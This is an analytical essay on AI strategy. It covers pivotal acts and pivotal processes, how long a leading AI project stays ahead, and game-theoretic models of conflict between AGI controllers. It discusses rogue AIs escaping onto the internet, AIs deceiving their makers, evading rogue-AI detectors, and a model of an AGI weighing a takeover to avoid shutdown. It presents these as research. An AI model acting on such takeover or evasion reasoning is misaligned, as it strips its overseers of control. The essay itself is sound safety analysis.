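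The clearest example so far is a programme in which companies use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by May 2026. In June, after weeks of work with its partners and the US government, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). No single participant could have secured all that software, and none had to coerce anyone.

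Repairs have been much slower. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 flaws that the project had reported to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, or about 6%. Until someone fixes a flaw and users install the repair, any other AI good enough to find it could still exploit it. A slow takeoff helps if the repairs catch up before models of similar ability spread.

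One reader who liked Christiano's idea raised three worries about it. First, an intelligent attacker targets the weakest point, so fixing nine vulnerabilities out of ten may achieve very little. Second, ordinary rivalry prepares countries for the wrong attacks. Great powers spy on each other and learn to guard their secrets, but none of them wants to release a plague that kills everyone, so they have less reason to prepare for one. Third, a more sophisticated economy may be easier to disrupt, because companies design supply chains for profit in peacetime.

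The plan also depends on the AIs being aligned. If companies hand over jobs, computers and military equipment to AIs that only appear trustworthy, they give rogue AIs the free energy they meant to deny them. The misleading safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe would therefore damage this part of Christiano's plan too.

### What planning a pivotal act does to a laboratory

Critch's main objection to pivotal acts is about the years before anyone carries one out. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) considers an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. His examples of force are hacking, tiny robots that destroy chips, media campaigns to get competitors closed, and threats to do any of these.

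An institution planning a pivotal act must hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people make poor partners, and other organisations will stop wanting to work with them. As the staff grows, existing employees will suspect that newcomers who question the plan are ready to betray it. The chief executive also has reason to be nervous, since an employee who would wreck a competitor's computers for the greater good might one day leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. If the team gets a powerful AI, there will be pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and people under such pressure act rashly.

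Competitors will also hear of the plan, at least from staff who change jobs. They then have more reason to race, because whoever wins will control the future and decide whose theory of alignment gets tried. They may also fear that an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. Critch expects both reactions to make everyone take more risks.

A slow takeoff makes these problems last longer. Before a fast takeoff, a laboratory could talk about a pivotal act for ten years without frightening many people, because its AI would obviously be incapable of one until the last few weeks. In a slow takeoff, the AI is impressive for years before it is strong enough to carry out the act, and the threat is believable for most of that time. More people also learn of the plan as staff leave. If 200 employees know of it and the laboratory replaces 15% of them each year, 30 former employees know of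 it after one year and 150 after five. The laboratory also has to decide again, with each new model, whether to use it for the act.

One reader replied that the laboratory's original intentions hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would persuade its owners to carry out a pivotal act if it was a good idea and to abandon it if not. That may be so once the AGI exists, but it would not reduce the fear and distrust in the years before.

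### Emergency powers and pivotal processes

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet or a country builds one unsafely. He suggests disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, which would do less collateral damage than explosives. But he opposes AGI laboratories planning to build these capabilities themselves, because an AGI that invades other people's property is frightening even if it works as intended, and it may be deceiving its makers.

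He accepts that somebody has to stop unsafe AGI projects, but denies that the first group to build a safe AGI has to do it. Before that group has AGI, it will have other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential people who didn't believe in them, and those people can help bring in regulation.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines a pivotal process as a series of actions by many institutions that together achieve what a pivotal act would achieve. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters disables any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them, and each state installed them on its own territory. Critch thinks the process would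 be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would look like a conspirator, though he doesn't claim that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that the example sounds mild only because it is vague. He argued that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refuse. He asked whether the plan included violence against them, and who would control the weapons. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

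Commenters on the post pointed out that the detectors are a problem too. Unreliable detectors will disable computers everywhere if they trigger too easily, and a clever AI will get past them if they don't trigger easily enough. Reliable detectors would have to be right from the start or receive constant updates, in which case a rogue AI could attack whoever writes the updates. A state would also have to decide what to do when its detectors found a suspected rogue AI in another country.

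### Can anyone persuade the outsiders?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that Critch had no believable account of how demonstrations lead to regulation. His comparison was gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. By 2022 there had been alarming demonstrations and plenty of proposals for regulation, and the world had still not banned it. AI should be harder, he argued, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and because there is far more money in AI. Another reader answered that states might respond differently to something that threatens them directly, such as a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government. (Covid had put several governments under great strain, a third pointed out, and that hadn't produced a ban either.)

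Wentworth also said that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of acting together. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for competitors' reactions. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act as if it happened without the years of preparation that alarm everybody else.

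Wentworth's estimate looks far too high if the act must have a lasting effect. A reader asked what the laboratory would do after burning the GPUs, when every government regarded it as an enemy and could rebuild the chip factories. Wentworth agreed that burning them once would not be pivotal unless something also prevented new ones from being made. He suggested propaganda written by an AGI, or tiny machines that keep destroying GPUs, though not as serious proposals. The reader thought any real version would require the laboratory to become something like a world government, which is not obviously easier than persuading existing governments.

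Critch's position also has a gap. One reader summed it up by saying that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. No single body acts for humanity, and telling a worried laboratory that shutdown powers are a job for the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can get the United Nations to take the job. Critch names states and companies as participants in a pivotal process, but he doesn't say which of them would go first or why the rest would follow. Several readers asked for one concrete process that would leave the world safe, and nobody produced one.

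Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts shameful. He argued that if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need one, people should be able to think about it carefully beforehand, because otherwise somebody will improvise one at the last minute. He also pointed out that "safer" can mean either causing less harm oneself or leaving the world in less danger. When American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but many more people came to harm for lack of testing. Likewise, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but the world may be in more danger. He also worried that involving many participants in a process would obscure its weak steps and slow down the most careful group when it had only a few years.

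Bensinger's opponent in that discussion thought the stigma on LessWrong was instead against gentler proposals, which many people there dismissed as naive. He complained that the definition of a pivotal act leaves out questions such as which small shifts would together change how AI developers behave. Bensinger estimated that if something saves the future, there is a 2–5% chance it will be a pivotal process, and his opponent gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance.

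The harms Critch describes come from laboratories that intend to carry out a pivotal act, and outsiders can study such acts without most of those harms. In practice, the study is hard to separate from the intent, because people who discuss pivotal acts are often friends with people who work at AI laboratories, and some work there themselves.

### Defence systems and political ability

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", prefers to talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. The phrase leaves open whether the system would be one dramatic action or a permanent institution. It also leaves open Critch's question of who should be in charge, including whether one party or many would run the system. Such a system would require an aligned AI capable enough to be useful in it, and Kosoy wants alignment researchers to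 aim for that. This keeps Yudkowsky's point that protection takes real power, without his assumption about how somebody would use it.

A reader of Critch's first post suggested that technical and political ability are partial substitutes. Someone who could build an aligned, planet-sized AI in a basement would need nobody's permission, while a person who already ruled the world could change its policies without AI. Real plans need some of both, and a shortage of one increases the need for the other. A slow takeoff reduces the leader's technical advantage, so any plan requires more political ability.

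The same reader suggested preparing for shocks in advance. A shock such as a pandemic changes what governments care about, though it doesn't make them wiser. Somebody who had met the regulators, built the vaccine factories and designed the emergency trials before Covid would have got approval much faster. A slow takeoff will probably bring several shocks, and those who have a detailed proposal ready will get more out of each one.

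### What each view assumes about institutions

Christiano's plan requires the least from institutions. Software maintainers, security agencies and AI companies can each do something useful within their existing jobs, without a treaty. But they have to act on evidence that many people still dispute, and faster than AI improves. The repair figures for software flaws give little reason to expect that speed. Critch's story requires more. Governments have to restrict AI itself as well as repair what it can break, and enough of them have to do so in compatible ways before anyone builds an AGI that they can't stop.

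In a slow takeoff, the years of evidence that might persuade a government to regulate AI also draw its attention to whoever has the strongest AI. A laboratory that plans to act alone must therefore explain why officials would ignore both the evidence and the laboratory, or else have a government as a partner. Governments may also see a threat in a particular rival long before they agree on rules that bind themselves. They would then stop the laboratory from acting alone, but the pivotal process would never start either.

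## Models of how long a leader stays ahead

A slow takeoff seems to rule out a pivotal act by one actor, because the runner-up is never far behind. But if everything moves faster during takeoff, a lead of a few months might be worth what a lead of decades used to be. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, made this case, and its author later found a mistake in it. (Daniel Kokotajlo is a forecaster who went on to co-write *AI 2027*, a scenario of a fast takeoff.)

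### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and asked how large a lead would have been decisive at the historical pace. He compared countries using Elo ratings, which rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. If that is right, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. Thirty years of progress would take three years at ten times the speed and less than four months at a hundred times.

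He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would get this kind of advantage in a slow takeoff. A well-meaning project might then help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, which would be a pivotal act. He didn't expect such a project to conquer anybody.

The comparison with Germany is questionable. One reader pointed out that Germany in 1939 depended on fuel and materials that the world of 1910 couldn't supply, so its tanks would soon have stopped. The reader also noted that the United States invaded Afghanistan with roughly a thirty-year lead in weapons and still suffered a political defeat. Another objected that the thirty-year figure applies to great powers. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double about seventeen times to match the rest. Kokotajlo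 replied that Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's people and wealth when he landed, but ruled the country three years later.

Kokotajlo's toy model describes how one project could get three years ahead. Each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. A project can use its own hoard and everything that has been published, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The leader doesn't have to do more research than the rest of the world combined, because the other projects can't use each other's secrets, while the leader can use whatever they publish. The project with the biggest hoard therefore finds ideas fastest, and its hoard grows fastest.

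He thought a project could keep its secrets for long enough. Spies and leakers would still work at human speed, and the Soviet Union, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, built its bomb four years after the United States. Investors or a rich parent company could fund the project in the meantime, so it wouldn't have to sell anything that revealed its methods.

### Ideas and clock time

The mistake was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals find 30 ideas a year, they need three years to reach the leader's present position. If progress speeds up tenfold and they find 300 a year, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need 900 such ideas.

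If every project kept all its ideas to itself, the leader could gain a growing advantage in ideas without getting further ahead in time. Suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the leader has 200 ideas when the runner-up has 100. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the runner-up is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp to a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

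Real projects share many of their ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of what accelerates the leader accelerates its rival equally. The leader gets slightly further ahead, but the rival needs far less time to cover that distance. He concluded that the more widely a takeoff is spread over different projects, the less likely any of them is to get a decisive strategic advantage, which is close to the opposite of what he had argued in 2019. He made an exception for concentrated research. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically important work at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still get a decisive strategic advantage.

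A reader then asked why time should matter at all, when the power to take over surely depends on what the leader knows and its rivals don't. Kokotajlo said maybe, and admitted that his model was a bit rough here, since it measured the lead in years but also let the number of years required shrink.

The thirty-year lead that was decisive in the industrial era amounts to 900 ideas at 30 ideas a year. The three-year lead that is supposed to replace it also amounts to 900, at 300 a year. A leader with 90 secret ideas therefore has a tenth of what it needs at either speed, and faster progress helps only if the leader also finds and keeps secrets faster. So the 2019 argument works only for a project that makes most of its own progress, not for one that mostly builds on public knowledge.

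### What a lead of a few months is worth

The link between a lead in time and a lead in capability can be put into numbers. As an illustration, suppose that capability doubles every *d* months for everyone and that the runner-up follows the leader's path *t* months later. The leader is then *t/d* doublings ahead, so its AI is 2^(*t/d*) times as capable:

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
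|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

To become eight times as capable as anyone else, a leader needs a three-year lead if capability doubles yearly, but only a three-month lead if it doubles monthly. The top row fits a reading of Christiano in *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the dispute. On that reading, the runners-up have AI almost as good as the leader's, so they can fight back fairly effectively, and they soon catch up.

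The doubling time may itself get shorter, particularly if AIs do the AI research. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) works through this for whole economies. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, one that is twice as big stays twice as big. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger one pulls away. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the equation

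Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size and k sets the pace. Take two economies of size 2 and 1, with k at 0.05 a year. The larger is twice the size of the smaller at the start, three times after five years and eleven times after nine. Yet the smaller one is ten years behind throughout, just like the second car on the ramp. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that once AIs do the research, any gap in capability can only grow, and at an accelerating pace. This equation bears that out for the gap in size, but only because the two economies learn nothing from each other.

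Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. If each doubling of capability is harder and takes longer than the last, a leader who stays three months ahead will see its advantage shrink from 2 times towards 1.19 times. Being eight times as capable also doesn't correspond to a fixed military advantage. A small improvement might be enough to break into every rival's computers, while even a huge one might not affect a rival's nuclear submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that military strength will depend mainly on having many important weapons such as drones, in which case no single step in AI capability would be decisive.

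### Theft, copying and computing power

The formula assumes that rivals have to repeat the leader's work, but they could steal the result. *Against racing to AGI* argues that current security can't stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A thief with the skill to use and improve the model, and enough chips to run it, could eliminate most of a lead almost immediately.

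Rivals may also be on a different path because they have more computing power or use it differently. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says the United States has about five times China's computing power, but that Google, probably the American company with the most chips, has only about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, and OpenAI has 5–10%. Progress depends on how much computing power goes into a single project, so a country with fewer chips could catch up, or even lead, by pooling them.

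Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds copying and computing power into a model of a leader and a follower. The follower advances by a fixed amount *a* each month through its own research, and also copies a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and it copies 13.2% of the gap each month. The follower starts out advancing nearly 17 points a month, and at that rate it is about six months behind. But if the leader stops advancing, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to copy each month. After six months it still has 31 points to go, and it needs about twelve months in all to catch up. A leader that stopped improving its AI in order to check it, or to use it for a pivotal act, would therefore have more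 time than its six-month lead suggests.

How long a follower takes to catch up depends on where its progress comes from. In the fuller version of Gan's model, where research speeds up as AI improves, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from copying and takes twelve months to catch up. A follower equally far behind that has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing needs only 4.4 months. Halving the rate of copying adds about three months to the first follower's twelve, and cutting its own research speed by a quarter adds one and a half.

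Chips also accumulate while nobody is using them for research. If both sides pause for two years and the follower then secretly restarts, it catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's judgement and fitted the model to them to get the 81%. The model shows how a follower could be six months behind and need twelve months to catch up, but it is not independent evidence that any real follower would.

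### Companies and states

Christiano's own objection to the 2019 argument was that a company that hoards its technology gives up the income it could earn by letting others use it. It then has less to spend on research and falls behind in computing power. Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, which had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. But he came to see that such losses would be harder to sustain in an economic boom, because investors who could afford a secret project one year would be poor compared with the next year's investors.

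A company might get round this by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. It would be easier for a government, which can tax the whole booming economy and fund a project that publishes nothing. Christiano agreed that a major power might well pull ahead of the others in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen faster as progress accelerated. He didn't extend this to companies. He thought a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and would be better called a "coalition of states".

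Even a state would struggle to outgrow the rest of the world if other countries worked together. Forethought points out that a country with 25% of world output can't outgrow the countries producing the other 75% if they trade with one another, because the larger bloc grows faster. It would need more than half of world output. Reaching that share is more plausible than it may seem, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Stopping technology from spreading would be harder. The government would have to ban its own companies from making some very profitable sales abroad, and keep the ban in place while foreign engineers reverse-engineered every chip and robot they could get.

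Even a company with an AI monopoly would find it hard to outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it has $1 trillion worth of factories, robots and other physical capital, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. To overtake them in nine months, it would have to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. At that rate, overtaking the rest would take nearly nine years, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought now considers faster doubling more plausible, because the company would by then have AI well beyond AGI.

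### Turning intelligence into power

Kokotajlo returned to the argument in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, saying that human engineers will still need months or years to take apart a foreign product and learn to make it. If the leader's technology is advancing at a hundred times the normal speed, a six-month lead is like fifty years of military progress, and whatever the engineers copy will be obsolete before they finish.

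Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, replied that the rivals would have AIs too, and he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. Kokotajlo accepted this for rivals with equally good AIs. But he thought AIs six months behind would be far slower, and Davidson granted that they might be too slow if software improved as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

That left them disagreeing mostly about physical capital, such as factories. Both thought that a leader who owned more than half of the world's useful physical capital before its rivals caught up in AI could outgrow them. Davidson doubted that physical capital would be doubling in under three months that soon. He also pointed out that established firms, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, could hold out for a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with a rival. Kokotajlo expected the leader to buy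 such firms, hack them or hire away their staff.

Machines seem likely to improve more slowly than software. *The industrial explosion* estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, and notes that robots take longer to build more robots than AI takes to make better AI. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

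If output doubled every year, a six-month lead would give the leader 1.41 times its rival's output, by the formula above. If software doubled every month, the same lead would make its AI 64 times as capable. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode, suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean thirty years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. With yearly doubling, reaching twice the GDP would take a one-year lead. I'm also wary of equating double the GDP with thirty years of technological advantage, since an economy can double by building more of the same robots, without gaining the weapons of thirty years later.

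There is also a more direct reason to think that physical constraints will limit how much intelligence can speed up progress. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that new physical technology requires experiments, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. In Luuk's simulation, an agent chooses hypotheses to test and builds on those that work. A more intelligent agent chooses better, but its tests take just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where tests were a hundred times faster.

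Better choices also have a limited value. In the simulation, an agent with intelligence *β* picks the best hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking one is

β + (1 − β)r.

If half of the hypotheses are productive, an agent with a cleverness of 0.9 makes progress only 1.7 times as fast as one with 0.1, because guessing works quite well. If almost none are productive, it is up to nine times as fast. The leader therefore has a big advantage only when productive hypotheses are rare, and it still has to wait for the tests.

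The limit of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1, so it depends entirely on the numbers assigned to the two agents. The fixed length of a test is also an assumption. A better scientist might design a test that answers ten questions at once, or run thousands of tests in parallel. Kokotajlo imagined superhuman AIs that work out the theory beforehand and then pay laboratories around the world to do the few experiments they still need. He gave this more than a 5% chance of producing something like nanotechnology within three months, and Davidson agreed.

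Slow experiments delay the leader's rivals too, so they don't by themselves shorten the lead, but they do give the rivals time to react. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and needs two years of testing and construction to build a decisive weapon. After three months, its rivals will have AI as good as the leader had at the start, and they can use it during the remaining 21 months to build defences or attack the construction sites. If the weapon took only one month, the leader would finish it before the rivals had that AI.

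Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where an AI can run its experiments at the speed of a computer. A lead of weeks might therefore be long enough for a leader to sabotage its rivals' software. Mandatory approvals would slow it down. In the digital simulation, they cut the advantage of an agent at 0.9 over one at 0.1 from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. But rivals could restore the wrecked systems from backups or train new ones. To prevent that permanently, the leader would need inspectors or control of the chip factories, both of which take much longer to put in place.

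## Models of conflict when several parties control AGI

If no leader stays far enough ahead to stop the others, several parties end up with AGIs of similar ability. The danger then depends largely on whether any of them could gain by attacking. Herd expects whoever attacks first to win, which would make such a world close to hopeless. In simple models, the first attacker wins only if many conditions hold, but small changes in the parameters can break a standoff that would otherwise last.

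### When would the world need a preemptive act?

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act assumes that nobody can defend against a hostile superintelligence once it is running, so somebody has to prevent it from running at all. Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, works out when that would be true. The world needs a preemptive act if conflict between powerful AIs comes down to some weapon with both of these properties:

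1. It favours the attacker over the defender, or the smarter side over the side with more resources.
2. Somebody can develop and use it cheaply or secretly.

A weapon favours the smarter side to the extent that intelligence can make up for smaller numbers. Suppose two AIs command fleets of drones, and one AI is 50% smarter than the other. If the less intelligent AI could win with 10% more drones, resources decide the fight, and humanity starts with nearly all the resources. If it would need a thousand times as many, even a slight edge in intelligence is overwhelming. In a slow takeoff, the leader's AI is never much smarter than the runner-up's, so a great deal depends on how much military advantage a slight edge gives.

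A weapon's cost determines whether a ban on it can work. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but making them takes scarce uranium and large, conspicuous plants, and only nine countries have them. If anybody could make one at home, no treaty would help. Tyre doesn't find bans on expensive weapons very reassuring either, since governments would have to foresee what the next generation of AIs might invent and ban it in time. Governments able to do that could presumably ban AGI instead.

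If no such weapon exists, many AIs of roughly equal ability could deter one another from attacking. An aggressor would face all the others and lose, so each AI would do better to help punish aggression than to join it. This works only if the strongest AI is not far ahead of the next and the AIs do not collude against everyone else.

### Attackers choose where to fight

Tyre thinks the dangerous conditions probably hold, because an attacker can choose the kind of conflict where it has the best chance, while a defender has to be ready for every kind. If there are twenty kinds, and each has an independent 95% chance of favouring the defender, the probability that all twenty do is about 36%.

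New technology also repeatedly shifts the advantage between attack and defence. Cannon dominated naval warfare until ironclads were built, and submarines had the advantage over merchant ships until the ships sailed in convoys. Even if defence has the advantage when the first AGIs arrive, a later generation of AIs may invent something that reverses it, perhaps within months. A slower takeoff gives defenders more time to counter each new weapon before the next appears.

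A reader of the post objected that history contains few weapons that win outright. By Tyre's argument, Russia should have been able to choose the most favourable way of attacking Ukraine and win easily, but it could not. German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the First World War, yet Germany lost. Tyre was unsure what to make of this and offered two replies. First, aggressors usually want their victims' land and wealth, so they rarely use the most destructive means they have. Second, one-sided conflicts end quickly or never start, so people remember the evenly matched ones.

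I think the submarine example is the more damaging one. Choosing the best front helps only if winning there is enough to win the war. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, 2025) says explicitly that defence fails entirely if the attacker can win in a single domain, provided that victory there is enough for a takeover. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether it would be enough. A bigger technological gap makes that more likely, which is one more reason to expect less danger from a rival that is slightly ahead than from one that is far ahead.

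Tyre's conditions could also hold without justifying Herd's fear, because a weapon can favour the attacker without favouring whoever attacks first. Nobody can stop a large nuclear attack, but a country with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate, and it too can choose where to strike. To win, the first attacker must also destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, or not care about retaliation. An AI that needs neither cities nor people might care much less about retaliation than a government would.

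A slow defeat is still possible. Tyre describes a smarter AI, or a group of them, that trades well, makes better products and speeds up its own research for months or years. Eventually it has more resources as well as more intelligence, and can win a fight whose outcome depends on resources.

### A first strike as a stag hunt

Herd's comparison with a Prisoner's Dilemma implies that attacking is the better choice whatever the others do, but that depends on the odds.

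Take two parties with equally good AGIs, and suppose that winning a war is worth 1 to each of them, peace 0.8, and losing 0. A party whose rival strikes it first also gets 0. A first strike succeeds with probability 0.6, and a failed one counts as losing. If *q* is the chance that the other side will strike, then

- striking first is worth 0.6,
- waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *q*).

Striking has a higher expected value than waiting only if 0.6 is more than 0.8 × (1 − *q*), which requires *q*, the probability that the other party attacks, to be above 25%. A party that is certain the other won't attack keeps the peace and gets 0.8. A party that puts the risk of attack at 30% strikes, because it expects only 0.56 from waiting.

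This is a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare if he doubts the others. Peace is the best outcome for everyone, but both peace and mutual attack can sustain themselves. Each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. If one government learns that its rival puts the risk at 30%, it should expect a strike and therefore strike too, even though neither wanted a war.

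The game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma only if a first strike succeeds more than 80% of the time, because striking then beats even a guaranteed peace. The table shows how likely an attack must be for striking to be the better choice, when peace is worth 0.8 and when it is worth 0.9.

| Chance that a first strike succeeds | Peace worth 0.8 | Peace worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 33% |
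| 70% | 12.5% | 22% |
| 80% | 0% | 11% |
| 90% | always pays | 0% |

Two assumptions make the example too pessimistic. The first is that a side that decides to strike always strikes first. If both sides might decide to strike, and each is first half the time, the threshold in the 60% case rises from 25% to 40%. The second is that a failed strike is no worse than losing. If failure means a nuclear war worth −1, striking is worth only 0.2 and is the better choice only when the other side is more than 75% likely to attack. Herd's description therefore fits a world in which first strikes are very reliable. Where they are less reliable, the danger comes from mistrust.

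Races to build AGI can have the same structure. *Against racing to AGI* starts from the usual argument for racing, which assumes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it is left behind. The paper then lowers the payoff for a joint race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. It also raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks further, and the result is a stag hunt. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

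Before the last step, restraint and racing are equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is better against one that doesn't, so the slightest doubt about the rival is enough to make a government race. The conclusion that cooperation is in everyone's interest therefore depends heavily on cooperation being worth more than just not racing, for instance because it comes with inspections.

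A plan for a pivotal act can itself push a wary rival into a race. *Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* compares two versions of a race. In one, the first project to finish stops all the others, so the world runs the risk of catastrophe once however many projects are racing. In the other, nobody stops anybody and each project adds a risk of its own. Suppose that each project has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, worth −1, that no AGI is worth 0, that one's own friendly AGI is worth 0.2, and that a rival's is worth −0.2. If the rival races:

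- Staying out is worth 0.75 × (−0.2) − 0.25 = −0.40.
- Joining a race that the winner will end is worth −0.25, since each side wins half the time and the gains and losses cancel out.
- Joining a race that nobody will end is worth about −0.44, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 44%.

Joining is better only if the winner will carry out a pivotal act, since a second project then adds no danger. If the rival stays out, racing is worth −0.10 and staying out is worth 0, so nobody wants to start. The post's writer did not check the original calculations carefully, but the mechanism is simple enough to confirm by hand. The mechanism is a more precise version of Critch's worry that a laboratory's plans to shut down its competitors will make them race.

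All these games have people making the decisions. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AGI that decides for itself whether to seize control. It gets a reward of *r* in every period that it keeps running, and people shut it down with probability *p* in each period. Its discount factor *γ* is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Cooperating is then worth

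*r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

and taking over, at a one-time cost *C*, is worth

*γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

With *γ* at 0.99 and *p* at 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward, and taking over is worth 99 minus whatever the AGI loses in the fight. An AGI that cares only about its reward would therefore fight even if it lost a great deal of reward by doing so. Saklakov proves that there is no stable peace if the AGI loses nothing by confronting people, because people who understood this would shut it down first.

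The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt might fail and leave the AGI with nothing, but carries no other penalty, the AGI needs a 51% chance of success to attempt it. If people become nervous and raise the risk of shutdown to 10% per period, the value of cooperating falls to about nine periods' reward, and a 9% chance of success is enough. Here too, people's fear makes an attack more likely, unless the AGI's own aims make it unwilling to fight. Saklakov leaves open what happens with several AGIs, which might join forces against people or fight one another.

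### How risk grows with the number of controllers

If each of *N* parties has a probability *p* of launching a disastrous attack in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 1%, the yearly risk is 4.9% with five controllers and 63% with a hundred. To bring the risk with a hundred controllers down to 1% a year, *p* would have to be about a hundred times smaller. Over ten years, five controllers at 1% each give a 39% chance of an attack, which is consistent with Herd's view that a handful of governments might survive with superintelligences, but not indefinitely.

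The formula also links the number of controllers to the stag hunt. If each of thirty controllers has a 1% chance of attacking, any one of them faces a 25% chance that at least one other will attack. In the two-party example, striking first becomes the better choice at about that level of risk. If the same threshold applies to thirty parties, each controller's 1% chance of attacking could rise very quickly.

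But a strike against 29 rivals is harder than a strike against one. If an attacker had to disable each rival separately and had a 60% chance each time, it would have a 13% chance of beating four rivals and almost no chance of beating all 29. One reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* made a similar point, that an aggressor faces a natural alliance of everyone else, so having more parties may deter attacks. This would not deter an attacker who is willing to wreck the world without winning, or who has one weapon that would disable everybody else at once.

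The controllers' decisions to attack would not be independent. A false alarm or a crisis over Taiwan could make many governments consider attacking in the same week. If each of a hundred controllers had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one attack would be 63% if they decided independently. If they all acted on the same signal, so that all attacked or none did, the risk would be 1%, though the attack would be far worse. Controllers who rely on the same AI model may also share its mistakes. An attack by one party also changes what the others do, most obviously by provoking retaliation.

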